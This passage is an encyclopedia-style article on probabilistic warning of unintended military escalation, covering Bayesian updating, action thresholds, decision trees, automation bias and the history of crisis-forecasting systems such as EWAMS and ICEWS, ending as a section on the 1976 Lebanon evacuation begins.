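# Probabilistic warning of unintended escalation and decision trees for de-escalation in military command

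## Escalation, warning probabilities and decision trees: the basic ideas

Probabilistic warning is the practice of assigning a probability to a future event, such as an attack or a border clash, and revising it as reports come in. A decision tree is a diagram of choices, uncertain events and outcomes that a staff can use to calculate the expected loss from each choice. Since the 1970s, military commands have tried to use both in crises, mostly to foresee an enemy's attack and to rank possible responses. The same calculations apply to unintended escalation, in which a crisis grows worse although nobody has chosen to make it worse, but this danger fits the usual warning system less well.

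A warning of that kind has little value unless it comes with possible responses. The subject therefore includes de-escalatory options, actions meant to lower the risk of further fighting, such as a hotline call, a pause in operations or a visible pull-back.

### From the watch centre to the political leader

Warning begins in a watch centre, where officers receive sensor readings and reports day and night. An intelligence staff judges what these mean, and an operations staff works out how the force could respond. The operations staff then proposes courses of action to a commander, who chooses among those within his or her authority and refers the rest to a political leader. A warning normally enters this chain near the bottom, as a reading or an analyst's estimate, and an option enters in the middle, as a staff proposal. By the time the leader hears of either, several people have decided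 that it was worth passing on.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a real warning chain, set out in a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. Operators detect an event against background noise such as aurora or solar glare. They then separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not, and notify the command centres. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses any attack on North America, and the information goes on to the president, the defence secretary and the Canadian government, among others. The chain is part of NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the systems that carry warnings and orders for nuclear forces. A warning may come minutes ahead, when a satellite has detected a launch, or days ahead, when analysts have inferred an intention. Warnings of unintended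 escalation are mostly of the slower kind, which leaves time for a telephone call.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model of an analyst's decision about when to warn a leader of a possible attack. The analyst has seen some signals and can either alert the leader now or wait for more. An early alert may be false, and even a true one has drawbacks, such as lost training. A late alert can be as bad as none, because the response plan needs a minimum number of hours or days to work. The model assumes that the analyst and leader agree on how bad each outcome would be, but in a real command they may not.

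Software can assist at any of these points. A decision support system is software that gives analysis, forecasts or recommendations to a human decision-maker. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel finds such systems at many levels of command, on timescales from months in planning to seconds in air defence.

### Escalation by choice, by misreading and by accident

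Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. Importantly, significance depends on how the participants see an action, so one side can escalate without meaning to. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war.

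Deliberate escalation happens when a side crosses such a line more or less knowingly, in the hope of gaining from it. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is an example. In inadvertent escalation, a side acts on purpose but does not see that its act crosses a line that matters to the other. For example, as United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950, American officials considered whether China would intervene and dismissed the possibility. China had tried to signal its intention, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the United States had missed the message. Accidental escalation starts with an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. Unintended escalation covers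 both the inadvertent and the accidental kind. The London case shows that deliberate retaliation can follow an accident within a day, so there may be little time in which a warning is useful.

Distinguishing the kinds of escalation matters in practice because they call for different remedies. Threats may deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but they do nothing about one that does not realize it faces that choice. That government needs an explanation of which actions would count as escalation. Preventing accidents requires training, sound rules of engagement and firm control of one's own units. The RAND analysts add that these remedies can conflict. Measures to deter an attack may make accidents more likely, and gestures of reassurance may persuade an opponent that it can escalate at little risk.

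Warning that an enemy is about to attack is a different task from warning that two sides are misreading each other. Strategic Command's instruction, as Hayes quotes it, defines strategic warning as notice that "enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent", which leaves out hostilities that neither side means to initiate. To warn of those, a staff would also have to watch its own side's exercises, patrols and public statements, and consider how they look from the other capital. The right response may also be the opposite, because raising readiness helps protect against an attacker but gives an already frightened opponent more reason for fear. Spies or sensors might discover an attacker's plan, but when escalation is unintended there may be no decision to discover in advance. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, governments often do not know how they would react to an act such as the destruction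 of a satellite until it happens.

Inadvertent escalation is also hard to forecast statistically because it is rare. Few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, as an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out. Inadvertent steps within a crisis or a war are surely more common, but they are still rare enough to make forecasting difficult.

### What one alert does to a probability

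A warning tool uses indicators, which are observable signs such as a count of hostile acts or a troop movement. How much an alert should change a person's belief depends on how often the tool is right and on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general. Probability here means a degree of belief, as in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on how to treat imperfect signals from radars and satellites. Bayes' rule gives the consistent way to revise such a belief.

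Suppose that serious crises begin in 1 per cent of months. A tool raises an alert in 90 per cent of the months that precede a crisis and also, falsely, in 10 per cent of the months that do not. Over 1,000 months there will be 10 crises, and the tool will catch 9. There will also be 990 quiet months, and the tool will raise an alert in 99 of them. So 108 alerts have 9 crises behind them:

P(crisis | alert) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3 per cent.

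Many people told that the tool "detects 90 per cent of crises" would guess a far higher chance of a crisis after an alert. After an alert, a crisis is eight times as likely as before, but because the starting chance was very low, eleven alerts in twelve are still false alarms (warnings with no event behind them). When no alert sounds, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. It doesn't fall to zero because once in the 1,000 months the tool will produce a miss, an event that comes without a warning.

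The base rate matters as much as the tool. In a month of high tension, when experience suggests a 10 per cent chance of a crisis, the same alert raises the chance to 50 per cent. If the true rate is one month in a thousand, the alert raises it to only 0.9 per cent. For events with as few recorded cases as inadvertent war, nobody knows the base rate to within a factor of ten, and that uncertainty carries over to the probability after an alert.

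The detection rate divided by the false alarm rate measures how strong an alert is as evidence. Here the ratio is 90/10, or 9. An alert multiplies the odds by that ratio, from 1:99 to 9:99, which is 1:11, or 8.3 per cent again. A second alert from an independent tool of the same quality would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the chance to 45 per cent. If the second tool reads the same news reports as the first, its alert adds almost nothing, and a staff that counts it as fresh evidence will badly overestimate the danger. Blum and Paté-Cornell built dependence between signals into their model for this reason.

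The ratio also shows why misreadings are hard to detect. If a country disperses its aircraft in 90 per cent of the cases where it is preparing to attack and in 75 per cent of those where it fears an attack, the ratio is 1.2. A photograph of empty hangars may then be strong evidence that something is wrong but almost no help in telling which of the two explanations is correct.

Silence can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when the Japanese fleet kept radio silence. They conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. The chance of any particular attack remained fairly low, but the consequences were grave enough that a running estimate of that chance might have helped those in charge.

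How far a command can rely on such numbers depends on two further properties. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, there will be a crisis in about 8 of every 100 months that it rates at 8 per cent. The second is that the forecasts rise before crises and fall in quiet times. A forecaster who says "1 per cent" every month is perfectly calibrated in the example above, but the forecast is useless because it is the same before a crisis as in a quiet month.

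The other is the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Any tool that turns a score into an alert has a cut-off, and lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose that, with a lower cut-off, the same tool catches 98 per cent of crises but raises a false alarm in 30 per cent of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, it would catch 0.8 more crises on average and raise 198 more false alarms.

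According to Hayes, Strategic Command balances speed against the risk of false reports differently for different users. Short-range missiles reach troops in a war zone so quickly that theatre commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning because there is little room for error. Soldiers who take cover after a false report lose some time, but a false report of a nuclear attack could start a nuclear war. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile message, as a guard against mistakes. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action, which removes the check when an erroneous message would be most dangerous.

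False alarms also make people less likely to heed later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assumed that users of weather warnings comply less often as false alarms accumulate, and found that this drop in compliance changes the probability at which a forecaster should issue a warning.

### When a warning justifies a step

An 8.3 per cent chance of a crisis may sound too small to act on. Whether it is depends on the price of acting. Let a crisis cost L, in whatever units the staff has agreed on, and let a precaution cost C and avert a share e of the loss. If the probability of a crisis is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution is the better choice when

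C + p(1 − e)L < pL, that is, when p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability at which the preferred option changes. With L = 50 and e = 0.4, the precaution saves 20 if the crisis occurs. A step that costs 1 is then worth taking above 1/20, or 5 per cent, and one that costs 10 only above 10/20, or 50 per cent. The alert at 8.3 per cent lies between these thresholds, so it supports a small, reversible step, such as calling the other side's headquarters or postponing an exercise, but not a large one, such as recalling a fleet.

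The rule comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, traces it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). The paper uses the rule to value one forecast for many users, some of whom should act on a slight chance of a storm and others only when a storm is nearly certain. The simplest form of the rule assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss, so the threshold for acting is C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a 30 per cent chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20 per cent of the loss it prevents, but not one that costs 40 per cent.

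The formula requires a well-calibrated forecast, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) makes explicit. If a tool forecasts 8 per cent when the true probability is 3 per cent, a step with a threshold of 5 per cent will be taken needlessly. The answer also depends on the costs entered. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies the same logic to bridges and finds that placing a high value on lives and reconstruction produces earlier warnings and more false alarms, while placing a high value on uninterrupted traffic does the opposite. The paper presents its threshold as conditional on its cost figures. A military command has even less to base such figures on, because there is no established estimate of what a war would cost.

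For unintended escalation, the expected cost of a precaution should also include the risk that it alarms the other side. Suppose the low-cost step, with its cost of 1, has a 2 per cent chance of being misread and starting a crisis that was not otherwise coming. Its average cost in a quiet month then rises from 1 to 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2. At a crisis probability of 8.3 per cent, its total expected cost rises from 3.5 to about 4.4, compared with about 4.2 for doing nothing. The alert no longer justifies the step, because the threshold has risen from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent. This favours options that the other side is unlikely to misread, though even a pull-back carries some risk if the opponent did intend to attack and takes it for weakness.

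### Drawing the choice as a tree

A formula for a single step is not enough when there are several options or when one choice follows another. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977), a manual sponsored by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), explained the alternative, decision trees, to American defence staffs. Decision analysts had already used such methods during a crisis, the Lebanon evacuation of 1976.

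The tree grows from left to right. A square marks a choice, with one branch for each option. A circle marks a chance event, with a branch and a probability for each possible result. Every path ends in an outcome, with a value for how good or bad it is. Two rules determine where choices and events go in the tree. A choice goes where the decision maker must commit irrevocably, not where he or she first thinks about it. An event goes where the decision maker learns of it, not where it occurs. The second rule is important in a crisis, because an opponent may have given an order days before anyone on the other side finds out.

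To solve the tree, the analyst works backwards from the right, which the handbook calls folding back. The analyst replaces each circle with its expected loss, found by multiplying each branch's loss by its probability and adding the results, and each square with the lowest expected loss among its options. This gives a single figure for each choice open now.

Here is the running example in that form, after one alert and without the chance of provocation. The costly step now averts 80 per cent of the loss, since a staff would hardly consider a step with ten times the cost and the same effect. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option for the same outcome.

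| Option | Cost if a crisis comes | Cost if none comes | Expected cost at 8.3% | Regret if a crisis comes | Regret if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 4.2 | 30 | 0 |
| Cheap step (cost 1, averts 40%) | 31 | 1 | 3.5 | 11 | 1 |
| Costly step (cost 10, averts 80%) | 20 | 10 | 10.8 | 0 | 10 |

The minor step has the lowest expected loss. The drastic step has a lower expected loss than doing nothing once the probability of escalation exceeds 25 per cent, but it is better than the minor step only above 45 per cent. A staff that offers a leader only inaction and a drastic step therefore makes the drastic step look reasonable at far too low a probability.

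Expected regret always ranks the options in the same order as expected cost. But a commander who wants to minimize the worst possible regret would choose the costly step, whose worst regret is 10, over the cheap one, whose worst regret is 11, whatever the probability. This rule is cautious in one sense, but it is also reckless, because a command that followed it would take drastic steps on almost no evidence.

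The commander can also wait for a second, independent reading with the same error rates before acting. There is a one in six chance that it too raises an alert. The probability of a crisis is then 45 per cent, and the cheap and the costly step tie at an expected cost of 14.5. Otherwise the probability drops back to 1 per cent and the commander does nothing, at an expected cost of 0.5. Folding back gives waiting an expected cost of 14.5/6 + 0.5 × 5/6, or about 2.8, which is better than the 3.5 for acting now. This assumes that the crisis does not break out before the second reading arrives. If 47 per cent or more of crises would, it is better to take the cheap step at once. Blum and Paté-Cornell put this problem of lead time at the centre of their model. They treat a crisis as moving from state to state with known probabilities, and use these to calculate how soon it is likely to reach the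 point of attack.

Barclay and colleagues acknowledged that expected cost suits only a decision maker who is neutral about risk. Someone with vast resources might be indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing a million dollars, but most people would not be, and it is hard to see why anyone should be neutral about the risk of nuclear war. They therefore replace money with a scale that reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. They also considered the structure of the tree, rather than the numbers, the most important part of the work and perhaps the hardest. For example, if the only branches for the opponent are "attacks" and "does not attack", a reassuring phone call will never come out as the best option, because the tree leaves out the possibility that the opponent is afraid.

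### Trusting the machine too much or too little

All of this assumes that the people in the chain give the tool's output the weight it deserves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define it as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies.

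Relying too heavily on automated aids leads to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's early report for NASA on cockpit-style aids, called it a commission error when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or even despite contrary signs. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a watch centre, an officer would make a commission error by reporting an attack because the screen shows one, although the radar is clear. An analyst would make an omission error by setting aside an embassy cable that raises concerns because the crisis index is green.

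The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine's advice and follow their own judgement despite evidence that the machine does better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that it can do as much harm as automation bias in military use. They also point out that a person free of one does not necessarily suffer from the other.

In the running example, an officer should put the probability of a crisis at 8.3 per cent after the alert. An officer who treats a crisis as practically certain shows automation bias, and one who stays at 1 per cent because "that thing is always going off" shows aversion. Whether an officer acts on the alert does not prove either fault. The minor precaution will be unnecessary eleven times in twelve, but taking it is still the right choice. Critics miss this when they judge a warning system by counting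 its false alarms, or a commander by whether the crisis came.

Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that busy operators can become complacent and stop checking the machine. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. A very accurate aid can make the problem worse, because experiments reviewed by Kahn and colleagues found more errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A tool for rare crises would also be right in most months, by staying silent, and its users would have very few chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

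The ICRC warns that a person can become a "rubber stamp" when one system merges many steps of analysis into a single recommendation, because they can do little except approve or refuse it. A tool that reported only a recommended step would hide the base rate, the error rates and the values assigned to each outcome, any of which an experienced officer might have good reason to dispute. Some of these inputs may not suit a machine at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises militaries to apply AI to narrow questions and leave the interpretation of an adversary's intent to human judgement. That advice is hard to apply to warnings of unintended escalation, because they depend on judging whether the other side is aggressive or afraid.

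## Forecasting crises from reported events: DARPA's 1970s system and its successors

In 1976 DARPA began developing the Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS) to turn press reports into monthly probabilities of an international crisis. It was meant for American intelligence analysts, especially those at the Defense Intelligence Agency's National Military Intelligence Center. Later conflict forecasting systems mostly have the same parts: coded reports, indicators, a file of past crises and a probability as the output.

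### From a news report to a probability

The system used event data, a list of who did what to whom and on what day. Coders read newspapers and assigned each reported act to one of 22 types. Ten types were cooperative, such as comment, consult, promise and agree, and the other twelve were conflictual, ranging from reject and accuse through warn and threaten to seize and force. The scheme came from the World Event Interaction Survey, a research project. By 1978 the file held more than 100,000 events going back to 1966, according to Hopple's (1978) *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project*, which describes a companion project.

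Davies and Bell (1978), in *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System*, show what an analyst did with this file. Seated at a graphics terminal that shared a distant minicomputer over a telephone line, the analyst chose two countries or regions, the direction of the acts and a period. The program then computed five indicators. Three were simple counts, of total, cooperative and conflictual events. The fourth, tension, measured how far hostile acts dominated. With C conflictual events out of a total of T,

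tension = 100 × (C/T) × (1 − 1/T).

In the first quarter of 1975, for example, the Soviet Union directed 16 acts at the United States, 6 of them conflictual, so the tension score was 100 × 6/16 × 15/16, or 35.2. The last factor lowers scores based on few events.

The fifth indicator, uncertainty, measured how widely the acts were spread over the 22 types. It is the entropy used in information theory, −Σ p log p, where p is each type's share of the acts, divided by its maximum, log 22. The score is 0 if all the acts are of one type and 1 if they are spread evenly over all 22. For those 16 Soviet acts (five consultations, three comments, three accusations and a few others), it is about 0.55.

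The system also reported each indicator as a z-score, which is the reading minus the average of earlier readings for the same pair of countries, divided by their standard deviation. In the second quarter of 1978 the Soviet Union directed 63 acts at the United States, about one and a half standard deviations above the earlier average. Standardising is sensible because a dozen accusations were routine between Moscow and Washington but would be startling between two friendly neighbours.

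The tension score is a poor detector of accidents, though. If the only event in a month is a shooting, T is 1 and the tension is zero. The score also gives a shooting the same weight as an accusation. In practice, a border shooting brings protests and accusations that would raise the score, but the indicator is then measuring the dispute over the shooting rather than the shooting itself.

The last step was to estimate the probability of a crisis. The developers had studied how a conflict indicator moved before and during 27 crises between 1966 and 1975, and used the results to make tables giving the probability of crisis at each level of the indicator. Many of the 27 crises were between Israel and its neighbours, so an estimate for two Latin American countries was based partly on events in the Middle East. The developers knew that regions might differ, and their tests on fourteen Middle Eastern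 crises suggested that the region needed its own version of the tension formula.

### The worked example: Eastern Europe in 1968

Davies and Bell illustrate the system with relations between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1968. The program found 297 events in both directions combined. The probability of a crisis was 0.23 in March, rose to 0.65 in May and returned to 0.23 in June. It peaked at about 0.8 in July, was 0.65 in August, when Soviet and allied forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and was 0.23 again in September. The same few values recur, as one would expect from a program that looks up each probability in a table with few steps.

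Davies and Bell ran this apparently successful example ten years after the event, so it isn't a forecast. The tables also came from crises of the same period, and the developers had used this invasion in their preliminary tests. For a fair test, they would have needed to fix the tables first and then apply them to crises that nobody had yet seen.

Even in hindsight the June figure is awkward. An analyst at the end of that month would have watched an alarm come and go, and would have been looking at the same number as in March, less than two months before the tanks crossed the border. Hopple takes up the problem with the counts for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia alone:

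| Month in 1968 | Conflictual events | Verbal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| May | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| June | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| July | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| August | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| September | 13 | 11 | 2 |

For this pair, the nine hostile acts in May gave a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.65 for Eastern Europe as a whole, so an analyst could change the May figure considerably by choosing a different partner for the Soviet Union. Hopple calls the May peak a false alarm because no crisis broke out that month. That is correct if the aim was to predict when troops would move, but three months' notice would have been close to ideal for calming a quarrel while that was still possible.

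The developers chose the first aim. Davies separated words from deeds, and the count of physical acts stayed at zero in May and June and rose only in July. He got the same result for the Sino-Soviet border clash of 1967 and the war between India and Pakistan in 1971. All three cases ended in violence, so they cannot show how often the count would have jumped without violence following. An indicator based only on physical acts will also give a later warning, when there is less left to prevent.

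Hopple's team also coded earlier crises from the *New York Times*. The volume of events tracked the approach to Pearl Harbor well, but did worse at signalling the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. It may have missed the approach to war in Korea because an American newspaper mostly reported what concerned Americans. Of the 771 events in the Korean file, which covered 19 months, 397 were between the United States and the Soviet Union and only 44 were between the two Koreas, where the war began. Coding added noise too. When pairs of trained coders read the same two weeks of news, their agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

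Watching every pair of countries equally closely would not have solved this. EWAMS recognised some 180 actors, which form more than 16,000 pairs. Hopple cites a count of 310 interstate security conflicts between 1945 and 1974, or about ten a year. If the system had raised a false alarm for one pair in a thousand each month, it would have produced nearly 200 false alarms a year. Analysts had to decide beforehand which pairs deserved attention, which takes the kind of judgement the system was supposed to support.

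### A poor fit with the watch centre

DARPA's contractors gave an interim version to the National Military Intelligence Center, where it was poorly received. *The Design and Transfer of Advanced Command and Control (C2) Computer-Based Systems* (1980), a report to DARPA by Computer Systems Management, Inc., lists the reasons. The interim version had no user manual, used too many research and statistical terms, and didn't reflect the needs of an analyst on daily watch. It was also hard to move to the Center's computer, which was heavily loaded and ran a different operating system. At a demonstration, a military analyst asked why he had to relearn all the nations of the world in three-letter academic codes when the armed forces already had two-letter ones.

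Some of these faults were easy to fix, and by November 1978 there was a manual. The mismatch between EWAMS and the watch analyst's job was harder to fix. A watch analyst has to decide during a shift whether something is worth reporting to superiors, but EWAMS gave a probability for the month. Its developers planned weekly and daily indicators, but most pairs of countries produce so few reported events that a weekly count is usually zero.

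Computer Systems Management, Inc.'s next report, *The Design and Development (D2) of Generic Microcomputer-Based Command and Control (C2)* (1980), described EWAMS as "still a system in search of a solution". Users worried about maintaining a large database, which for EWAMS meant reading and coding three newspapers indefinitely. The decision aids from the same DARPA programme needed no such database and attracted users far more easily. The contractor was paid to improve the transfer of such systems to users, so it had reason to dwell on past failures. However, its principal investigator, James Wittmeyer, had written the software design for the EWAMS prototype, so he knew the project he was criticising.

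Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd spent about two months in American warning centres for another DARPA project. They concluded in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* (1980) that there was not yet a satisfactory way to forecast international crises, which EWAMS attempted to do. They wanted computers to record what analysts had believed and when, because people forget their earlier views as they learn, and then cannot tell why a warning failed.

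### ICEWS and its 80 per cent

*The Impact of Early Warning on Institutional Responses to Complex Humanitarian Crises* (Schrodt and Gerner, 1998) reports that research on early warning then lay dormant for about a decade. It also cites a test published in 1972, in which 171 journalists, officials and academics answered 25 questions about foreign affairs and were right only about 64 per cent of the time. The statistical models of the State Failure Project, a 1990s study of collapsing governments, did about as well. The CIA concluded that because the models were right only two-thirds of the time, experts must continue to guide the assessment, but it offered no evidence that the experts did any better.

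DARPA returned to the subject in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). DefenceTalk's *Early Warning System That Predicts Crisis Events and Stability of Countries* (2007) reported that Lockheed Martin's first contract was worth $1.3 million over 15 months. According to Ward et al. (2012), the customers were the staffs of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American forces in each region. The staffs were to use forecasts of "instability events" to decide where to send resources. Software now read the news from about 250 feeds, and the forecasts combined statistical models with simulations of many interacting actors.

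Lockheed Martin puts the aggregate accuracy of these forecasts above 80 per cent. KDnuggets' *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (2011), which reprints part of a *Wired* article, cites lower figures from the DARPA programme manager's own paper: the modellers placed 4 of 16 rebellions, upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the right quarter, and 9 of 16 in the right year.

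Both can be true, because accuracy counts every quiet period that a model correctly calls quiet. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real crises that the model caught, here 25 per cent by quarter and 56 per cent by year. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right. In *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, Tikuisis, Carment and Samy tested a model on 25 countries, dividing time into half-months. About 6 per cent of these periods contained a crisis, so a rule that always predicted "no crisis" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy was usually above 90 per cent, but its precision and recall were too low and too erratic for practical use.

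The best-known dispute about ICEWS concerns the Arab uprisings of early 2011. *Wired*, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011), wrote that American military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on models of unrest, none of which was known to have predicted the upheaval in Egypt. One of the original ICEWS teams replied in Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013) that the project covered only Asia at the time. This is a good defence of the model, but a staff responsible for Egypt still had no forecast from ICEWS. Unless the display clearly marks which countries the model covers, users may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

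According to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, analysts using ICEWS forecast a possible domestic crisis in Paraguay three months before its parliament removed the president in June 2012. But one correct forecast means little unless we also know how many other countries had similar warnings that spring and stayed calm. Claims made after the event deserve even less weight. One researcher found that the tone of news coverage had dropped sharply before the Arab uprisings, but a specialist quoted in Scientific American's *News Mining Might Have Predicted Arab Spring* remarked that such signs are much easier to find "when you know where to look".

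### Continued fighting and new wars

Much of the apparent skill of conflict forecasts comes from predicting that current wars will continue. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are at war this month, and that next month 19 of them are still at war and a new war begins in one other country. The rule "same as last month" correctly identifies 19 of the 20 countries at war and raises one false alarm. Its recall and precision are both 95 per cent, even though it misses the new war, the only event that required a warning.

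Results for onsets alone are much worse. *Toward a New Generation of Conflict Prediction* (Ward et al., 2013) gives the following counts for a model of conflict onset. The data contain 33 real onsets. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Alarm when the probability exceeds | Onsets caught, of 33 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 26 | 10% |
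| 0.1 | 15 | 256 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 508 | 4% |

The counts also allow a rough check of calibration. Of the 242 forecasts between the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3 (12 hits and 230 false alarms), 5 per cent came true, whereas at least 10 per cent would have if the model had been calibrated. Between 0.3 and 0.5, only 1 forecast in 27 came true. The model's probabilities were therefore too high by a factor of two or more across most of its range, and a staff that took a precaution justified only above 10 per cent would often have taken it at a true risk of 5 per cent. The ranking was still of some use, since onsets were about twice as common in the band from 0.1 to 0.3 as in the band from 0.05 to 0.1. Such a forecast may justify a telephone call or a closer look, but hardly anything that requires major resources.

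The leading public system today is ViEWS, a violence early-warning system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, by country and, for Africa and the Middle East, by map squares about 55 kilometres across. Forecasts of deaths are more useful than forecasts of a yes-or-no "crisis" for planning relief or peacekeeping, because they distinguish a skirmish from a massacre. But most deaths occur where there is already a war, so a forecaster can again get a good overall score mainly by predicting continued fighting. The ViEWS researchers therefore held a competition to predict the change in deaths from the present level. Death counts are also a poor guide for a command worried about war between two nuclear powers, because a naval stand-off is recorded as zero deaths until someone is killed.

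The newest forecasting systems use language models and don't need a data set made for the purpose. A developer gives a general model a question, such as whether two named countries will exchange fire before a certain date, lets it search the news, and averages several of its answers into a probability. Such a system can answer a question that arose the same day and give reasons for an analyst to check. Tests on past crises can mislead because the model's training text may include the outcome, which is a new form of the flaw in the 1968 example. Scoring only questions whose answers nobody knew when the model replied avoids this problem.

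Even an excellent record on such questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If the true chance of a clash is 3 per cent and the forecaster always says 1 per cent, the error worsens the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. Nobody would notice that in an average over a few hundred questions, yet the forecaster has understated the risk threefold. Counting clashes directly also requires many forecasts. Over 100 such forecasts, there is about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one clash, which would be consistent with a true chance of 1 per cent.

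### Whether any of them forecasts unintended escalation

EWAMS estimated the chance of a crisis between two parties, ICEWS estimated the chance of instability, and ViEWS estimates deaths. None of them forecasts unintended escalation specifically, and all three would count an unintended war and a planned one as the same kind of event. One could ask a language model directly for the chance of unintended escalation, but its answer would be hard to score, because historians may argue for decades over whether anyone intended a given clash.

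The 22 event types in EWAMS describe actions without recording intent, so a coder enters "force" whether a frightened lieutenant fires without orders or a commander orders an attack. Douglass et al. (2024), in *Introducing ICBe*, break down written histories of a hundred years of international crises into events, with better coverage and precision than earlier datasets by their own tests. This gives researchers far more interstate crises to learn from than the 27 behind EWAMS. The dataset only records past events, however, so researchers would still have to build a forecast from it and decide which steps were unintended.

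A record of warnings scored as hits and misses would also mislead, because it would count a warning as a false alarm if somebody acted on it and so prevented the event. Schrodt and Gerner list this case among the ways a forecast can fail. If a tool is meant to prompt a reassuring telephone call, its best possible result would look like an error, and a developer who tuned it to reduce such errors would be training it not to warn in the cases where it helps most. The problem grows when one system both forecasts and advises, like the Chinese platform mentioned in Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020), which combines a predictive model of geopolitics with a system that recommends courses of action.

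Hopple's report does suggest the beginnings of a better method. It contrasts two accounts of how wars begin. In the deterrence account, an aggressor presses on until it meets resistance. In the spiral account, each side arms or protests out of fear, which frightens the other. The two should produce different patterns in event data. A spiral should appear as a chain of actions and reactions between the two sides. An aggressor should respond to friendly gestures with hostility or exploit them, but may back down when the other side is firm. A staff could therefore check how the opponent responded to each conciliatory act in the past few months, and treat a pattern of friendly replies as evidence that the opponent is afraid rather than intent on attack.

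Hopple warns that event data rarely reveal the arguments inside a government that lead up to a decision, so this evidence could only be suggestive. It also depends on the order of events, which monthly totals do not preserve. On a scale that weighs friendly acts against hostile ones, Japan's score for its conduct towards the United States fell from about +2 in September 1941 to −36 in October. A more belligerent cabinet took office in mid-October, but the monthly figure cannot show whether the hostility came before or after the change. The alarm of May 1968 has the same weakness. It was based on a monthly total of nine hostile acts that counted both governments' acts together, and the probability would have been 0.8 whether Moscow had made nine accusations or the two governments had been responding to each other.

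## A decision analysis used in a crisis: the Lebanon evacuation of 1976

EWAMS gave analysts a probability but did not show how to respond to it. In 1976, the staff of US European Command started with a decision they had to make without waiting for a good forecast. Lebanon was in civil war, and the Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's force in the Mediterranean, might have to evacuate Americans and other foreigners from Beirut. Twelve intelligence and operations officers had to recommend how ready the fleet should be, although nobody knew whether there would be an evacuation.

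*Decision Template Concept* (Kelly and Gulick, 1979) describes what the officers did. Kelly and Gulick wrote it for Decisions and Designs, Inc., which developed such methods and used the Lebanon case to demonstrate its software in the Pentagon, so this is a supplier's account of its own product. But it includes the officers' figures, so anyone can redo the calculations.

### Four postures and five outcomes

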